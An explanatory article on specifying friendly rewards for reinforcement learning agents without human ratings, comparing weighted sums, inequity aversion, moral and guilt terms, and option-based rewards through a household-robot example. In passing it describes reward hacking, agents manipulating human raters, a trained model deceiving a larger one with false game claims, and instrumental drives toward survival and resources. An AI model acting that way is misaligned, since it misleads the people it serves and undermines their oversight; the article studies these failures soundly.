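# Specifying a friendly reward for reinforcement learning agents without human-labelled examples

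## What a friendly reward is and what learning it without labels means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a number called the reward. Engineers have used it to build programs that play Go above human level and keep stratospheric balloons on course, and they now use it to shape how chatbots behave. Designers specify most of what they want from the program through the reward. If they want it to be considerate towards the people around it, the reward has to reflect consideration, and nobody has a reliable formula for that. Designers usually ask people to judge samples of the program's behaviour, then fit a reward to the judgements. A smaller body of research tries to derive a friendly reward from other sources, such as the options other people have, what they do, how they seem to feel, or a language model's assessment.

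### Agents, policies and returns

The agent is the learning program, and the environment is everything it acts on. At each step, the agent observes the state of the environment, takes an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. For a household robot, the state might be the positions of the robot, the doors and the residents, and an action might be stepping forward or pushing a handle. The reward function turns a state and an action into a number. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) write it as R(s, a) in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It may involve chance, so that in the same state the robot goes left 70% of the time and right 30% of the time. Training changes the policy to make its rewards as high as possible.

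What counts is the long-run total and not the next reward alone. This total is the return, and in its usual form it gives later rewards less weight:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives three steps from now adds 0.9³, or about 0.73, to the return. When γ is close to 0, the best policy favours immediate reward, and when γ is close to 1, it may accept a loss now for a gain much later. Because the environment and the policy can both involve chance, the agent aims for the highest expected return, which is the average over all possible outcomes.

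This scheme doesn't prescribe how the agent should earn its reward. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, counts that as a strength, because a designer only has to be able to score solutions, not find them. But this freedom also causes problems. A designer writes the reward with particular scenes in mind, and the agent, as it explores, ends up in scenes the designer never pictured, where the same rule rewards the wrong thing. Roy quotes the field's standard textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto: "The agent always learns to maximize its reward." Whether the learned behaviour is useful therefore depends on the reward.

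The true reward is the measure the designers care about. They can seldom compute it (it is "not directly accessible", in the words of *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026)), so they train the agent on a proxy reward, a stand-in that a computer can calculate. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) says that reward misspecification occurs whenever the proxy does not preserve the true reward's ranking of the possible outputs. The scores can differ as long as the ranking is the same, so a proxy that doubles every score does no damage. Ranking even one harmful action above a harmless one may do a great deal of damage.

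*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) sorts such errors by their origin. A household robot's proxy might reward both speed and care, which its owners value, but give speed too much weight (misweighting). It might use an open door as the sign that a resident is content, which measures the right thing by the wrong quantity (ontological misspecification). Or it might count breakages only in the kitchen (scope misspecification). The paper's experiments trained agents on nine faulty proxies and scored them on the true reward, which dropped in five cases. A flawed proxy is therefore often harmful, but not always. An agent that raises its proxy reward without serving the true one is reward hacking.

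### Several agents, each with its own reward

Friendliness involves at least two agents, and the standard model for this setting is the Markov game. In the definition from *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021), N agents share one environment. At each step all of them act, the state changes, and agent i receives its own reward r_i(s, a_1, …, a_N), which depends on the state and on everybody's actions. Each agent also has its own discount factor.

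One agent's action can thus raise or lower another's reward while its own stays the same. A cleaning robot whose reward mentions only dirt gets the same score whether or not it has shut somebody in the bathroom. Designers can account for such effects by making one agent's reward depend on another's. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes each of n agents by a private reward and an altruism level, a number for how much the other agents' outcomes matter to it. The game is zero-sum if every level is −1 and fully cooperative if every level is n − 1, and most situations of interest lie in between.

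When some of the agents are people, r_i is a modelling device, because a person like Ana doesn't receive a numerical reward when her door opens. Her r_i represents how well things go for her, as she would judge it, and the robot cannot observe it directly.

### Learning a reward from human comparisons

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set the pattern for the method that label-free work tries to replace. People watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. A neural network learned to score clips so that the probability of a person preferring clip 1 to clip 2 was 1/(1 + e^(R₂ − R₁)), where R₁ and R₂ are the two scores. Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of one point means a probability of about 73 per cent. The agent trained on the predicted scores while new comparisons kept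 coming in. People had to look at less than 1 per cent of what the agent did. They spent three to five seconds on each comparison and between 30 minutes and five hours on each experiment, and on simulated robot tasks 700 comparisons did nearly as well as the real reward. Human data for language models costs much more. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts a smaller contract for comparison data at about $500,000, with delivery typically spread over six weeks. ddkang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, estimates that human-labelled data of all kinds cost about 3.1 times as much as the marginal computing power for training the leading models. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models lists "preference selection" among the jobs it still gives to paid workers.

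Human ratings have other drawbacks besides their cost. Raters pass their weaknesses on to the reward, and Lambert lists a liking for flattery, long answers and answers that begin well. Kaufmann and colleagues report a concern that an agent may learn to manipulate its human teachers into giving feedback that is easier to satisfy, or to exploit their errors of judgement. A comparison records what the rater preferred, which may have little to do with how a third person fared. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), which sets out a programme for learning rewards from user feedback, explicitly leaves aside the question of whose preferences should count and deals with one agent and one user. Dropping the ratings does not by itself fix any of these defects. An agent can also manipulate a reward computed from Ana's smiles, and that reward can just as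 easily fail to count how Ben fares.

### What friendliness requires

Franzmeyer and colleagues start from a common description of altruism as behaviour intended to benefit others, sometimes at a cost to the actor. Intentions are hard to ascribe to a trained policy, so it is safer to define friendliness by what the agent brings about and how. A friendly agent benefits another person by that person's own standards, without manipulation and without harming third parties.

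"By that person's own lights" rules out benefits that exist only in the designer's opinion. For example, a robot that tidies a desk has not helped if the desk's owner works best in a mess. In their experiments, Franzmeyer and colleagues judge the helping agent by the reward that the other agent earns in its own task. This is the right measure, and it is easy to apply when the other agent is a program with a known reward. It is harder to apply to people, whose goals are difficult to state in full and may be ambiguous or contradictory.

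The condition about third parties needs terms for the people involved. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, distinguish the user, whom the assistant is there to help, from bystanders, who share the space and never agreed to be affected. Their example is a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the few good meeting rooms. This leaves the rest of the team with less flexibility, which the assistant's objective does not take into account. In simulated grid worlds, they trained assistants to increase the user's influence over later events (known as empowerment) and found that the bystander lost influence in 27 to 96 per cent of the randomly generated layouts, depending on the conditions. With the layouts held fixed, the rate still changed greatly with the assistant's objective, so harm to bystanders depends partly on which reward the designer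 picks. Whether a bystander counts as harmed also depends on the baseline. Yang and colleagues compare the trained assistant with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random, and a comparison with an assistant that does nothing might give a different result.

Manipulation means changing what a person wants, feels or believes to raise the reward. Without a rule against it, an agent could easily satisfy the first condition by talking people into wanting less. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) examines manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Of these, the designer of a reward has most control over incentives. A system's reward nearly always depends on what people do, so a system that can easily influence people will often have an incentive to change them, whether or not anyone planned it. Good advice also changes beliefs without being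 manipulation, and no reward function yet separates the two cleanly.

### Ana, Ben and the helper

A small invented example lets us compare candidate rewards numerically. A helper robot shares a house with Ana, the user, and Ben, a bystander. The helper has three actions: WAIT, HOLD Ana's door, or BLOCK Ben's door to free Ana's.

| Action | Rooms Ana can reach | Rooms Ben can reach | Payoff to Ana | Payoff to Ben | Cost to helper |
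|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAIT | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| HOLD | 8 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| BLOCK | 16 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 1 |

The payoffs measure how well each resident fares by that resident's own standards. They are part of the true reward, and the helper cannot observe them, but it can count rooms and knows its own costs.

HOLD is the friendly act under the condition that helping one person must not harm another, with WAIT as the baseline. It raises Ana's payoff by 4 and leaves Ben's unchanged. BLOCK helps Ana more, but it leaves Ben with nothing and shuts him in a single room. Judging by the residents' total payoff would favour BLOCK, which scores 9 to HOLD's 8, so a reader who rejects the condition will judge the example differently. None of the three actions changes what Ana or Ben wants, so the table has no bearing on manipulation.

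### Friendliness and cooperation that pays

HOLD gives the helper a reward of −1. Suppose Ana can repay the favour three steps later, giving the helper a reward of 2. With γ = 0.9, the repayment adds 2 × 0.9³, or about 1.46, to the helper's return. This outweighs the loss of 1, so the helper will hold the door even if its reward doesn't depend on Ana's welfare. With γ = 0.7, the repayment adds only 0.69, and the helper lets the door shut. If Ana is too ill to repay, the helper lets it shut at any discount factor. This kind of cooperation is useful and very common, but it lasts only while it benefits the helper, so it leaves out the people who have least to offer.

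A friendly reward contains a social-preference term, a part that depends on how others fare. The simplest version, which *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) adopts from research on human cooperation, is a weighted sum:

$$u = \alpha\, r_{self} + \beta\, r_{other}$$

An agent with β set to zero helps Ana only when helping benefits the agent, whereas one with a positive β counts her gain even when she can give nothing back. Both maximise their own reward, as every reinforcement learning agent does, so they are equally selfish in a formal sense, but in practice they differ in when they stop helping.

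Knowing how others are doing is not enough to make an agent help them. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) trained simulated agents to keep their own internal condition in balance, much as an animal keeps itself fed. Some agents could observe a partner's internal state; for others, the partner's distress also worsened their own state. In all three simple environments, helpful behaviour arose only when the partner's distress had this effect.

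### How label-free is label-free?

A label-free reward is one that designers obtain without having people rate, rank or correct the agent's behaviour. The definition has to be narrow because every source of reward needs some human input. Leike and colleagues list an explicitly written objective as one way users can convey their intentions, alongside demonstrations, scores and comparisons. Sources of reward differ in what human input they need and how much.

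AI feedback, in which a language model rates behaviour in place of human judges, draws the most on human input. The model has learned from a vast amount of human writing, and it often judges by principles that people wrote for the purpose. Anthropic's training method has its model Claude criticise and revise its own answers in the light of such a document, "rather than relying solely on human feedback", as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic states in *Claude's Constitution* that the text directly shapes Claude's behaviour. The word "solely" implies that some human feedback is still used. According to Lambert, nobody outside the laboratories knows the balance of human and AI comparisons behind the latest models, so an outsider can rarely tell how far a given model was trained without human labels.

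A reward can also be learned from recorded behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning, the designer collects examples of people acting and works out which reward would explain them. This requires no ratings, but someone still has to do the task, and Kaufmann and colleagues point out that people often do not behave as they would want a machine to behave.

Rewards based on feelings need an emotion detector. Yoshida and Man's agents learned to read a partner's outward signs by assuming that the partner's emotions work like their own. A robot cannot assume this of Ana, so its designer would have to train a detector on recordings of human faces or voices, which people have usually labelled. Those labels describe emotions rather than the robot's conduct, so the reward still narrowly meets the definition.

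Franzmeyer and colleagues call their method unsupervised because the helping agent receives no external reward or demonstrations and looks only at how many states the other agent can reach. That number depends on how the other agent moves, and in the experiments the other agent already had a policy trained for its own task. To use the method for Ana, a designer must supply a model of how she moves about the house or let the helper watch her long enough to form one.

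A formula written by the designer requires the least data. The weighted sum above needs no recordings, only two weights, α and β. But whoever sets the weights decides how much Ana matters, and leaving Ben out of the sum is also a choice. Even a formula like this draws on evidence about people. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* takes its terms from behavioural economics and social psychology, where they summarise how human subjects divided gains between themselves and others.

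## Writing the reward by hand

Machine-learning researchers have mostly tested social-preference formulas on groups of similar simulated agents that could all gain from one another. Several of the formulas go wrong for a household helper because it is in a different position.

### A weight on other people's payoffs

The weighted sum adds the helper's own reward, which is minus its cost, to w times the total of Ana's and Ben's payoffs. WAIT scores 4w, HOLD scores 8w − 1 and BLOCK scores 9w − 1. The helper waits when w is below 0.2 and blocks Ben's door when w is above 0.2. No positive weight makes it hold Ana's door, because BLOCK always scores w more than HOLD. If a designer finds the helper too passive and keeps raising w, the helper will switch directly from waiting to shutting Ben in his room.

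Separate weights for the two residents can fix this. HOLD ranks first if Ana's weight is above 0.25 and Ben's is more than one and a half times Ana's. But a designer could pick these weights only after deciding that HOLD was right, and a house with different doors would need different weights.

Experiments have shown the same weakness. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) tested several reward formulas in Clean Up, a standard game in which five agents share an orchard and a river. An agent earns a reward of 1 for each apple it eats. Waste builds up in the river, and apples stop growing unless some agents clean it, which earns them nothing. Agents that cared only about their own reward together collected 248 apples per episode. Adding the average of the others' rewards, multiplied by a weight, to each agent's own reward raised the total to 1,530, but the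 poorest agent got none of them. The two poorest agents did 96 per cent of the cleaning, while the richest ate a third of the apples and cleaned almost nothing. A sum counts an apple the same whoever eats it, so the reward did not discourage this division of labour.

Social value orientation, a variant from social psychology, weights the agent's own outcome by cos φ and the others' average by sin φ, so an angle φ of 0° is purely selfish and 45° counts both equally. The poorest agent fared no better under it, ending with about 5 apples out of 1,405.

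Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, raise other objections to rewarding every agent with the group's total. An agent receives reward for things it had no part in, which makes it harder to learn which of its own actions helped, and the problem gets worse as the group grows. Agents trained this way also adapt too closely to their particular partners. The total may be unavailable too, for example because some rewards are private.

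### Inequity aversion

Hughes and colleagues worked instead with a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999. It takes an agent's own payoff and subtracts a penalty for every gap between that payoff and somebody else's:

$$U_i = r_i - \frac{a}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_j - r_i,\,0) - \frac{b}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_i - r_j,\,0)$$

Here N is the number of agents, a sets the penalty for being behind, and b sets the penalty for being ahead. Hughes and colleagues compare the first penalty to envy and the second to guilt.

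The formula covers a single decision, after which all agents receive their payoffs at once. In a longer game, one agent may eat an apple now and another ten steps later, so comparing their rewards at either moment would be misleading. Hughes and colleagues therefore gave each agent a running total of its rewards, $e_j^t = \gamma\lambda e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t$, and compared the totals, with λ controlling how fast old rewards fade.

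Hughes and colleagues tested groups of five agents in Clean Up and in Harvest, where apples grow back only near other apples, so greedy picking destroys the orchard. In both games an agent could fine another, which lowered its own reward by 1 and the target's by 50. The strongest results came with a = 5 and b = 0.05. In Clean Up, groups of agents that disliked being ahead earned a high return, with two of the five doing most of the cleaning. This worked only when most of the group shared the dislike, and Hughes and colleagues call such agents "quite exploitable". In Harvest, a single agent that disliked being behind could save the orchard by fining the others when they overpicked, though the fines used up much of what the group gained.

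Fining can also become excessive. When Mohamed and colleagues ran the formula in their own version of Harvest with seven agents, the group's return averaged −1,935, which is so low that only fines could have produced it. The results varied enormously between runs, so the exact figure is unreliable.

The formula fails in a simpler way for the helper. The helper's own payoff is 0 if it waits and −1 if it acts. When it waits, Ana and Ben are each 2 ahead of it, and the score is −2a. When it holds the door, Ana is 7 ahead and Ben is 3 ahead, so the score is −1 − 5a. BLOCK gives −1 − 5.5a, so the helper waits whatever the value of a. The dislike of being ahead has no effect because the helper is never ahead.

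Fehr and Schmidt wrote the formula for people who earn money from the same experiment. They can sensibly compare their earnings, and an even split is often fair. But a helper has no welfare of its own, so Ana is always ahead of it, and anything it does for her widens the gap. The helper would even have a reason to harm her. If it could lock both residents in at no cost, so that everyone's payoff was 0, it would score 0, which is higher than −2a. Hughes and colleagues observed much the same in a game with two separate rooms of apples, where agents penalised for being behind pressed a button that destroyed the richer player's apples, although they gained no apples by it.

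### Moral principles and the situations they meet

A designer can also write a moral principle directly into the reward. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) did this in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents play games in pairs, and each agent chooses in every round whether to cooperate or defect.

| Type of agent | Reward in each round |
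|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Own payoff plus the other player's |
| Deontological (rule-following) | −5 for defecting against a player who cooperated in the round before, otherwise 0 |
| Equality | 1 minus the difference between the two payoffs divided by their sum |
| Kindness | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 |

A fifth type mixed equality and kindness half and half. The agents played 10,000 rounds of each of three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best known of the three, each player got 3 if both cooperated and 2 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 4 and the other player got 1.

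For the utilitarian agent, cooperating raises the total payoff from 5 to 6 against a cooperator and from 4 to 5 against a defector, so it should cooperate even with a partner who takes advantage of it every time. The equality agent gets its full reward when both players defect, although both could have done better. The deontological agent can defend itself against a defector, but it gets no reward for making anyone better off. Much also depends on which other agents are in the population. *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (2024) reports that in mixed populations some types of moral agent steered selfish ones towards cooperation.

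The same rewards can train a language model without any human ratings. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained Gemma2-2b-it, a small Google model, on the prisoner's dilemma. They called the two moves "action1" and "action2" so that the model could not recall the game from its training data. The reward was the model's own points in some versions, and in others the utilitarian sum, the deontological penalty, or points and penalty together. The model learned the moral strategies, and a version first trained to play selfishly could unlearn this with further training. In a summary of the work under the same title, Tennant (2024) reports that the deontological strategy carried over to four other games better than the utilitarian one. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that these games are too similar to the training game to show much about generalisation. The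 objection is fair, and Tennant and colleagues concede that a designer has to specify the rewards for each environment.

Unlike a matrix game, where one action is already labelled "cooperate", Ana's house has no labelled actions. Holding her door open is friendly when she is carrying a tray but intrusive when she has closed it to sleep. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction*, point out that harm means different things in different environments, and that people find some of their preferences hard to state. Rules can also contradict each other. They give an example from Isaac Asimov's stories, in which a robot stands still because moving either way risks breaking one of its laws, leaving its human colleagues in great danger. Ranking the rules would settle such conflicts, but people disagree about the ranking.

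Small changes in the situation can change behaviour a lot. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested language-model agents in games where the moral choice could lose them points. All the models cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma than in a public goods game, where players contribute to a common pot. One possible reason is that players can contribute part of the full amount in the public goods game, but must either cooperate or defect in the prisoner's dilemma. The models' choices also varied with the moral framing of the game and with whether an agent's survival was at risk. Good behaviour in one game is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will behave in another, and even weaker evidence of how it will behave in a house.

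### Guilt terms sized from human data

Whatever form the social-preference term takes, somebody has to choose its size, and researchers usually do so by trying several values. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, tried to read the size off human data instead. They used records of 40 people who chose between a sure payoff and a 50/50 lottery, sometimes for themselves alone and sometimes for a partner as well. In other rounds the partner chose for both. Every few rounds the participants rated their happiness from 0 to 100. Mehta and Shah took guilt to be the extra drop in happiness when a partner lost through the participant's choice rather than the partner's own. This came to 1.118, which they used as the weight w in the reward of a simulated player who picks the lottery:

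$$R = \tfrac{1}{30}\left(r_{own} - w\,\max(0,\; EV - r_{partner})\right)$$

EV is the lottery's expected value, so the player loses reward when the partner gets less than that. The trained agents chose the safe option 10 per cent of the time with w = 0, 15 per cent with w = 0.5, 40 per cent with w = 1 and 46 per cent with w = 1.118. People in the same situation had chosen it 48 per cent of the time.

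The close match is weak evidence. The weight of 1.118 has a standard error of 7.39, so the happiness ratings are compatible with a large guilt effect, none at all, or the reverse of guilt. Mehta and Shah acknowledge that the estimate is not statistically significant (p = 0.44) and treat it as a starting assumption. They also trained the agents only once at each weight, so a second run might not put 1.118 ahead of 1 again. People may also choose the safe option because they dislike risk to themselves rather than out of guilt. Measuring the weight is a good idea, but these data are not enough to do it.

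A guilt term is still useful in the house. It could subtract g from the helper's reward for every point by which its action leaves someone worse off than WAIT would. BLOCK leaves Ben 2 points worse off, so the penalty would be 2g. With illustrative weights, the formulas score the three actions as follows.

| Reward | WAIT | HOLD | BLOCK | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, w = 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | BLOCK |
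| Inequity aversion, a = 5 | −10 | −26 | −28.5 | WAIT |
| Rule against shutting people in, penalty 5 | 0 | −1 | −6 | WAIT |
| Guilt, g = 1 | 0 | −1 | −3 | WAIT |
| Weighted sum and guilt, w = 0.5, g = 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | HOLD |

A penalty for harm alone gives the helper no reason to help anyone, and a weight on the total payoff alone gives it no reason to avoid harming Ben. With both, the helper chooses HOLD whenever w is above 0.25 and g is more than half of w. The combination also works for a wider range of values than separate weights for Ana and Ben, and it would cover harms that don't involve doors. But to compute this reward, the helper must know Ana's and Ben's actual payoffs and what those payoffs would have been if the helper had waited.

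### When nobody can see the others' rewards

In a simulation, a designer can simply hand one agent the rewards of all the others. Ana has no such number to pass on, and Mohamed and colleagues note that self-driving cars from rival manufacturers have no reason to report their objectives to each other. They therefore trained agents that never see anyone else's reward. Each agent i learns a model f_i that predicts its own reward from what it observed, what it did and what it observed next. It then applies the model to the experience of another agent j:

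$$\hat{r}_{ij} = f_i(o_j, a_j, o_j')$$

The result estimates what agent i would have earned in j's place, and agent i uses this estimate instead of j's true reward in a standard formula. Mohamed and colleagues call these self-referenced preferences. They tried adding the social term to the reward and, separately, using the estimates only to adjust how strongly training reinforces each action. Inequity aversion worked better with the first method, and the weighted sum usually worked better with the second.

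One of their tests was Escape Room, where at least three of five agents must pull a lever, at a cost of 1 each, before the door opens and pays 10 to every agent standing at it. The best possible total is 17. Ordinary agents never learned to pull the lever and ended at about zero, while self-referenced agents with inequity aversion reached 17. In Clean Up the averages over eight runs were:

| Social-preference term | Source of others' rewards | Apples, whole group | Apples, poorest agent |
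|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 248 | 5 |
| Weighted sum | True rewards | 1,530 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | Own estimates | 1,286 | 83 |
| Inequity aversion | True rewards | 964 | 96 |
| Inequity aversion with look-ahead | Own estimates | 1,353 | 252 |

Surprisingly, agents using estimated rewards did better than agents given the true rewards, and the look-ahead explains much of the difference. Without it, an agent that has just eaten seems far ahead of one that is cleaning, even though apples will soon grow for the cleaner too, so agents with a strong dislike of being ahead stop eating. The look-ahead removes most of this false gap by adding each agent's expected future reward to the comparison, and it doubled the group's return in this game. The agents given true rewards didn't use it, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

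The estimates did worse in Harvest. Agents using the self-referenced weighted sum collected 416 apples, compared with 211 for ordinary agents and 657 for agents that saw the true rewards, although one agent took about 560 of the 657. A control that only rescaled each agent's own reward collected 302, and its poorest agent did better than the poorest agent under any social formula. Some of the apparent benefit of a social preference may therefore come from changing the scale of the reward.

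The method also requires each agent to receive the others' observations and actions during training, which in Ana's case would mean a record of what she sees and does. When the agents could see only part of the map, the weighted sum still worked but inequity aversion in the reward failed, because the look-ahead gave wrong estimates of how well the others were placed. The method also assumes that everyone values the same things. When two of the five agents in Clean Up valued apples twice as highly as the rest, no version of the training gave those two a share that reflected this.

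Ana differs from the helper far more than that. The helper's reward comes from the effort of pushing doors, so a model of that reward contains no information about what an open door is worth to a person. Mohamed and colleagues accept that their method does not cover agents whose rewards come from different events. The method suits groups of similar machines, but for people a designer needs some other observable proxy for how well things are going.

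### What happens to anything the formula leaves out

Even a reward built from measurable stand-ins covers only what somebody thought to include. For instance, if the weighted sum leaves out Ben, the helper blocks his door at a weight of about 0.14 instead of 0.2. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves under what conditions such omissions become disastrous.

One model describes the world by L attributes that a person values, s₁ to s_L, each with a minimum. The person's utility U(s) is continuous and increases with every attribute. Resources are limited, and increasing any attribute uses some of them. This is expressed as a constraint C(s) ≤ 0, where C is also continuous and increases with every attribute. The robot receives a proxy for U that increases with some of the attributes and does not depend on at least one other. It keeps changing the world until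 the proxy is as high as the constraint allows.

If this process converges, every ignored attribute ends up at its minimum. Suppose one were still above its minimum. The robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score, so the process would not have converged.

The main theorem deals with how bad the outcome can be, since losing an ignored attribute may not matter much. It requires that, for every level of utility u, the states that are both possible and at least as good as u form a compact set. Loosely speaking, pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. Under this condition, for any incomplete proxy, any attribute it ignores and any level u, however low, there is a threshold such that, if the attribute can fall below it, the robot eventually drives the person's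 utility down to u or lower. If the condition fails, there is an incomplete proxy that does not force this loss.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give three properties that together guarantee compactness. First, each attribute must have a form of diminishing returns, in which the extra utility per unit of extra resources never rises as the attribute grows, and approaches zero. Second, U and C must each be a sum of separate terms, one for each attribute. Third, each further unit of an attribute must use more than some fixed positive amount of resources.

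One example is a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, for a utility of 16. The proxy reward includes only revenue and engagement because they are easier to measure. As the system raises these two, diversity and well-being fall. Utility at first rises, reaching 20 when all four are at 5, so a designer who checked early would conclude that the proxy was working. If the system continues until diversity and well-being reach zero, revenue and engagement end at about 7.1 each and utility at 14.1, lower than at the start.

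The theorem's assumptions limit how far it applies to real systems. It assumes that the robot optimises without end and that every gain eventually requires a loss elsewhere. In the example, HOLD helps Ana and takes nothing from Ben, so the two residents' interests need not conflict at every step. Ben's payoff also can't go below 0, whereas the theorem's unlimited losses require an attribute that can fall very far. These limits are consistent with the earlier experiments, in which only some of the faulty proxies lowered the true reward. But the theorem applies whichever learning algorithm the robot uses, so a better optimiser does not prevent the problem. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that utility can improve if the robot keeps the ignored attributes unchanged, or if a person keeps revising the proxy. Another response is inverse reward design, which treats a written reward as evidence of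 what the designer meant.

### Cooperation without a friendly term

A designer can avoid writing a social-preference term by keeping each agent's own reward and changing how the agent learns. Ordinary reinforcement learning treats other agents as a fixed part of the environment. An agent trained this way tends to miss that its partner will learn to retaliate, so it learns to defect. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) confirmed this in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* for several families of language models, all of which became greedy in three games. They then trained models with a method called Advantage Alignment.

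An action's advantage is how much better things turn out after it than the agent could expect on average. Ordinary training strengthens an action in proportion to its advantage. With Advantage Alignment, agent 1 strengthens its action at step t in proportion to

$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma\, A^2_t \sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^1_k$$

where A¹ and A² are the advantages of the two agents and β sets the strength of the added term. The sum measures how well recent steps have gone for agent 1. If they have gone well, training also strengthens actions that benefit agent 2. If they have gone badly, the sign flips and training strengthens actions that hurt agent 2. The agent ends up with something close to tit-for-tat, which answers cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection.

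The hardest of the three games, Trust-and-Split, has two players dividing coins. In each round a private hand of rock, paper or scissors decides which player values a coin at 10 and which at 1. Each player sends one message and then claims a number of coins. The pair does best if both tell the truth and let the player who values the coins more have them all. Agents with ordinary training were honest about their hands and then claimed everything. Piche and colleagues also trained agents on the sum of both players' rewards, which is the weighted sum with w = 1. The average rewards per round were:

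| Training | With its own kind | Against selfishly trained agents | What the selfish agents earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Summing the players' rewards works almost perfectly when every agent is trained that way. An agent trained this way does very badly against a selfish player, because it values the other player's coins as much as its own and keeps giving coins away. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment miss some of the gains from cooperation but lose very little to defectors. Results were similar in a simpler game without messages, where unconditional cooperators earned 68 against defectors' 142, while agents trained with Advantage Alignment earned 82 against defectors' 87.

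The agents also resisted exploitation by an opponent that was still learning. Piche and colleagues trained a small model to play against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort. The small model learned to claim that scissors beat rock and demand the coins on that basis, and the larger model gave in. A model trained against an Advantage Alignment agent found no way to exploit it and learned to cooperate.

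The method is not yet dependable. Two of the eight training runs still ended in greedy play. The successful runs all used one family of models, and when Piche and colleagues tried another, all three runs broke down. The games had only two players. Training also requires the other agent's advantages, which depend on its rewards, so unseen rewards are again a problem, but only during training.

The method also doesn't produce the kind of friendliness Ana would need. The agents exploited partners that always cooperated, earning 44.9 to their partners' 37.1 in Trust-and-Split and 134 to 103 in the simpler game. They exploited partners less when those partners could retaliate. That may be acceptable between programs that bargain for different owners. But if Ana is too ill to affect the helper's reward, the helper's past advantages average zero whatever she does, so the added term doesn't consistently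 encourage it to open her door.

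## Rewarding the options other people have

The helper can't see Ana's payoffs, but it can see which rooms she can reach. Several research groups have used this kind of information to reward helpers for the number of options a person has, or for how much the person can change by acting. A program can calculate either one without knowing what the person wants.

### Why more options might help

The instrumental convergence hypothesis, which researchers usually raise as a warning about AI, holds that intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate ones, such as staying alive and gaining resources, because these are useful for almost anything. Franzmeyer and colleagues use the hypothesis to design agents that help. If some subgoals serve almost every goal, a helper can support a person whose goal it doesn't know by making those subgoals easier to reach.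 They speculate that one of the most general subgoals is the ability to reach many future states. An agent can usually reach more states if it has more resources, and it can reach no new ones if it dies or gets stuck.

Suppose Ana's house has 16 rooms and she wants to be in one of them, but the helper doesn't know which. The chance that she can reach the right room is 25 per cent if the helper waits, 50 per cent if it holds her door and 100 per cent if it blocks Ben's. A helper that knows nothing else about her goal serves her best by making as many rooms reachable as it can. The advantage of reaching more rooms shrinks when some goals are more likely than others. If Ana nearly always wants one of the four rooms she can already reach, access to the other twelve is worth little to her.

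Franzmeyer and colleagues cite a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues that makes the argument more precise. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions, each leading to its own set of futures. If the first set matches part of the second once the states are relabelled, the second action is more likely to be optimal under most ways of drawing the agent's goal at random. Franzmeyer and colleagues point out that this guarantees nothing about any one agent's goal. The theorem also describes what agents choose for themselves, so applying it to a helper assumes that people welcome from others what they would have chosen themselves.

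### Three measures of choice

Franzmeyer and colleagues define a person's choice by the state S she might be in n steps from now, which is uncertain because her behaviour involves chance. Discrete choice is the number of states that S can take with a probability above zero. This number is easy to understand but impractical to use when there are very many states, and a room Ana almost never enters counts as much as one she uses every day.

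Entropic choice takes the probabilities into account:

$$EC = -\sum_{s} P(S=s)\,\log_2 P(S=s)$$

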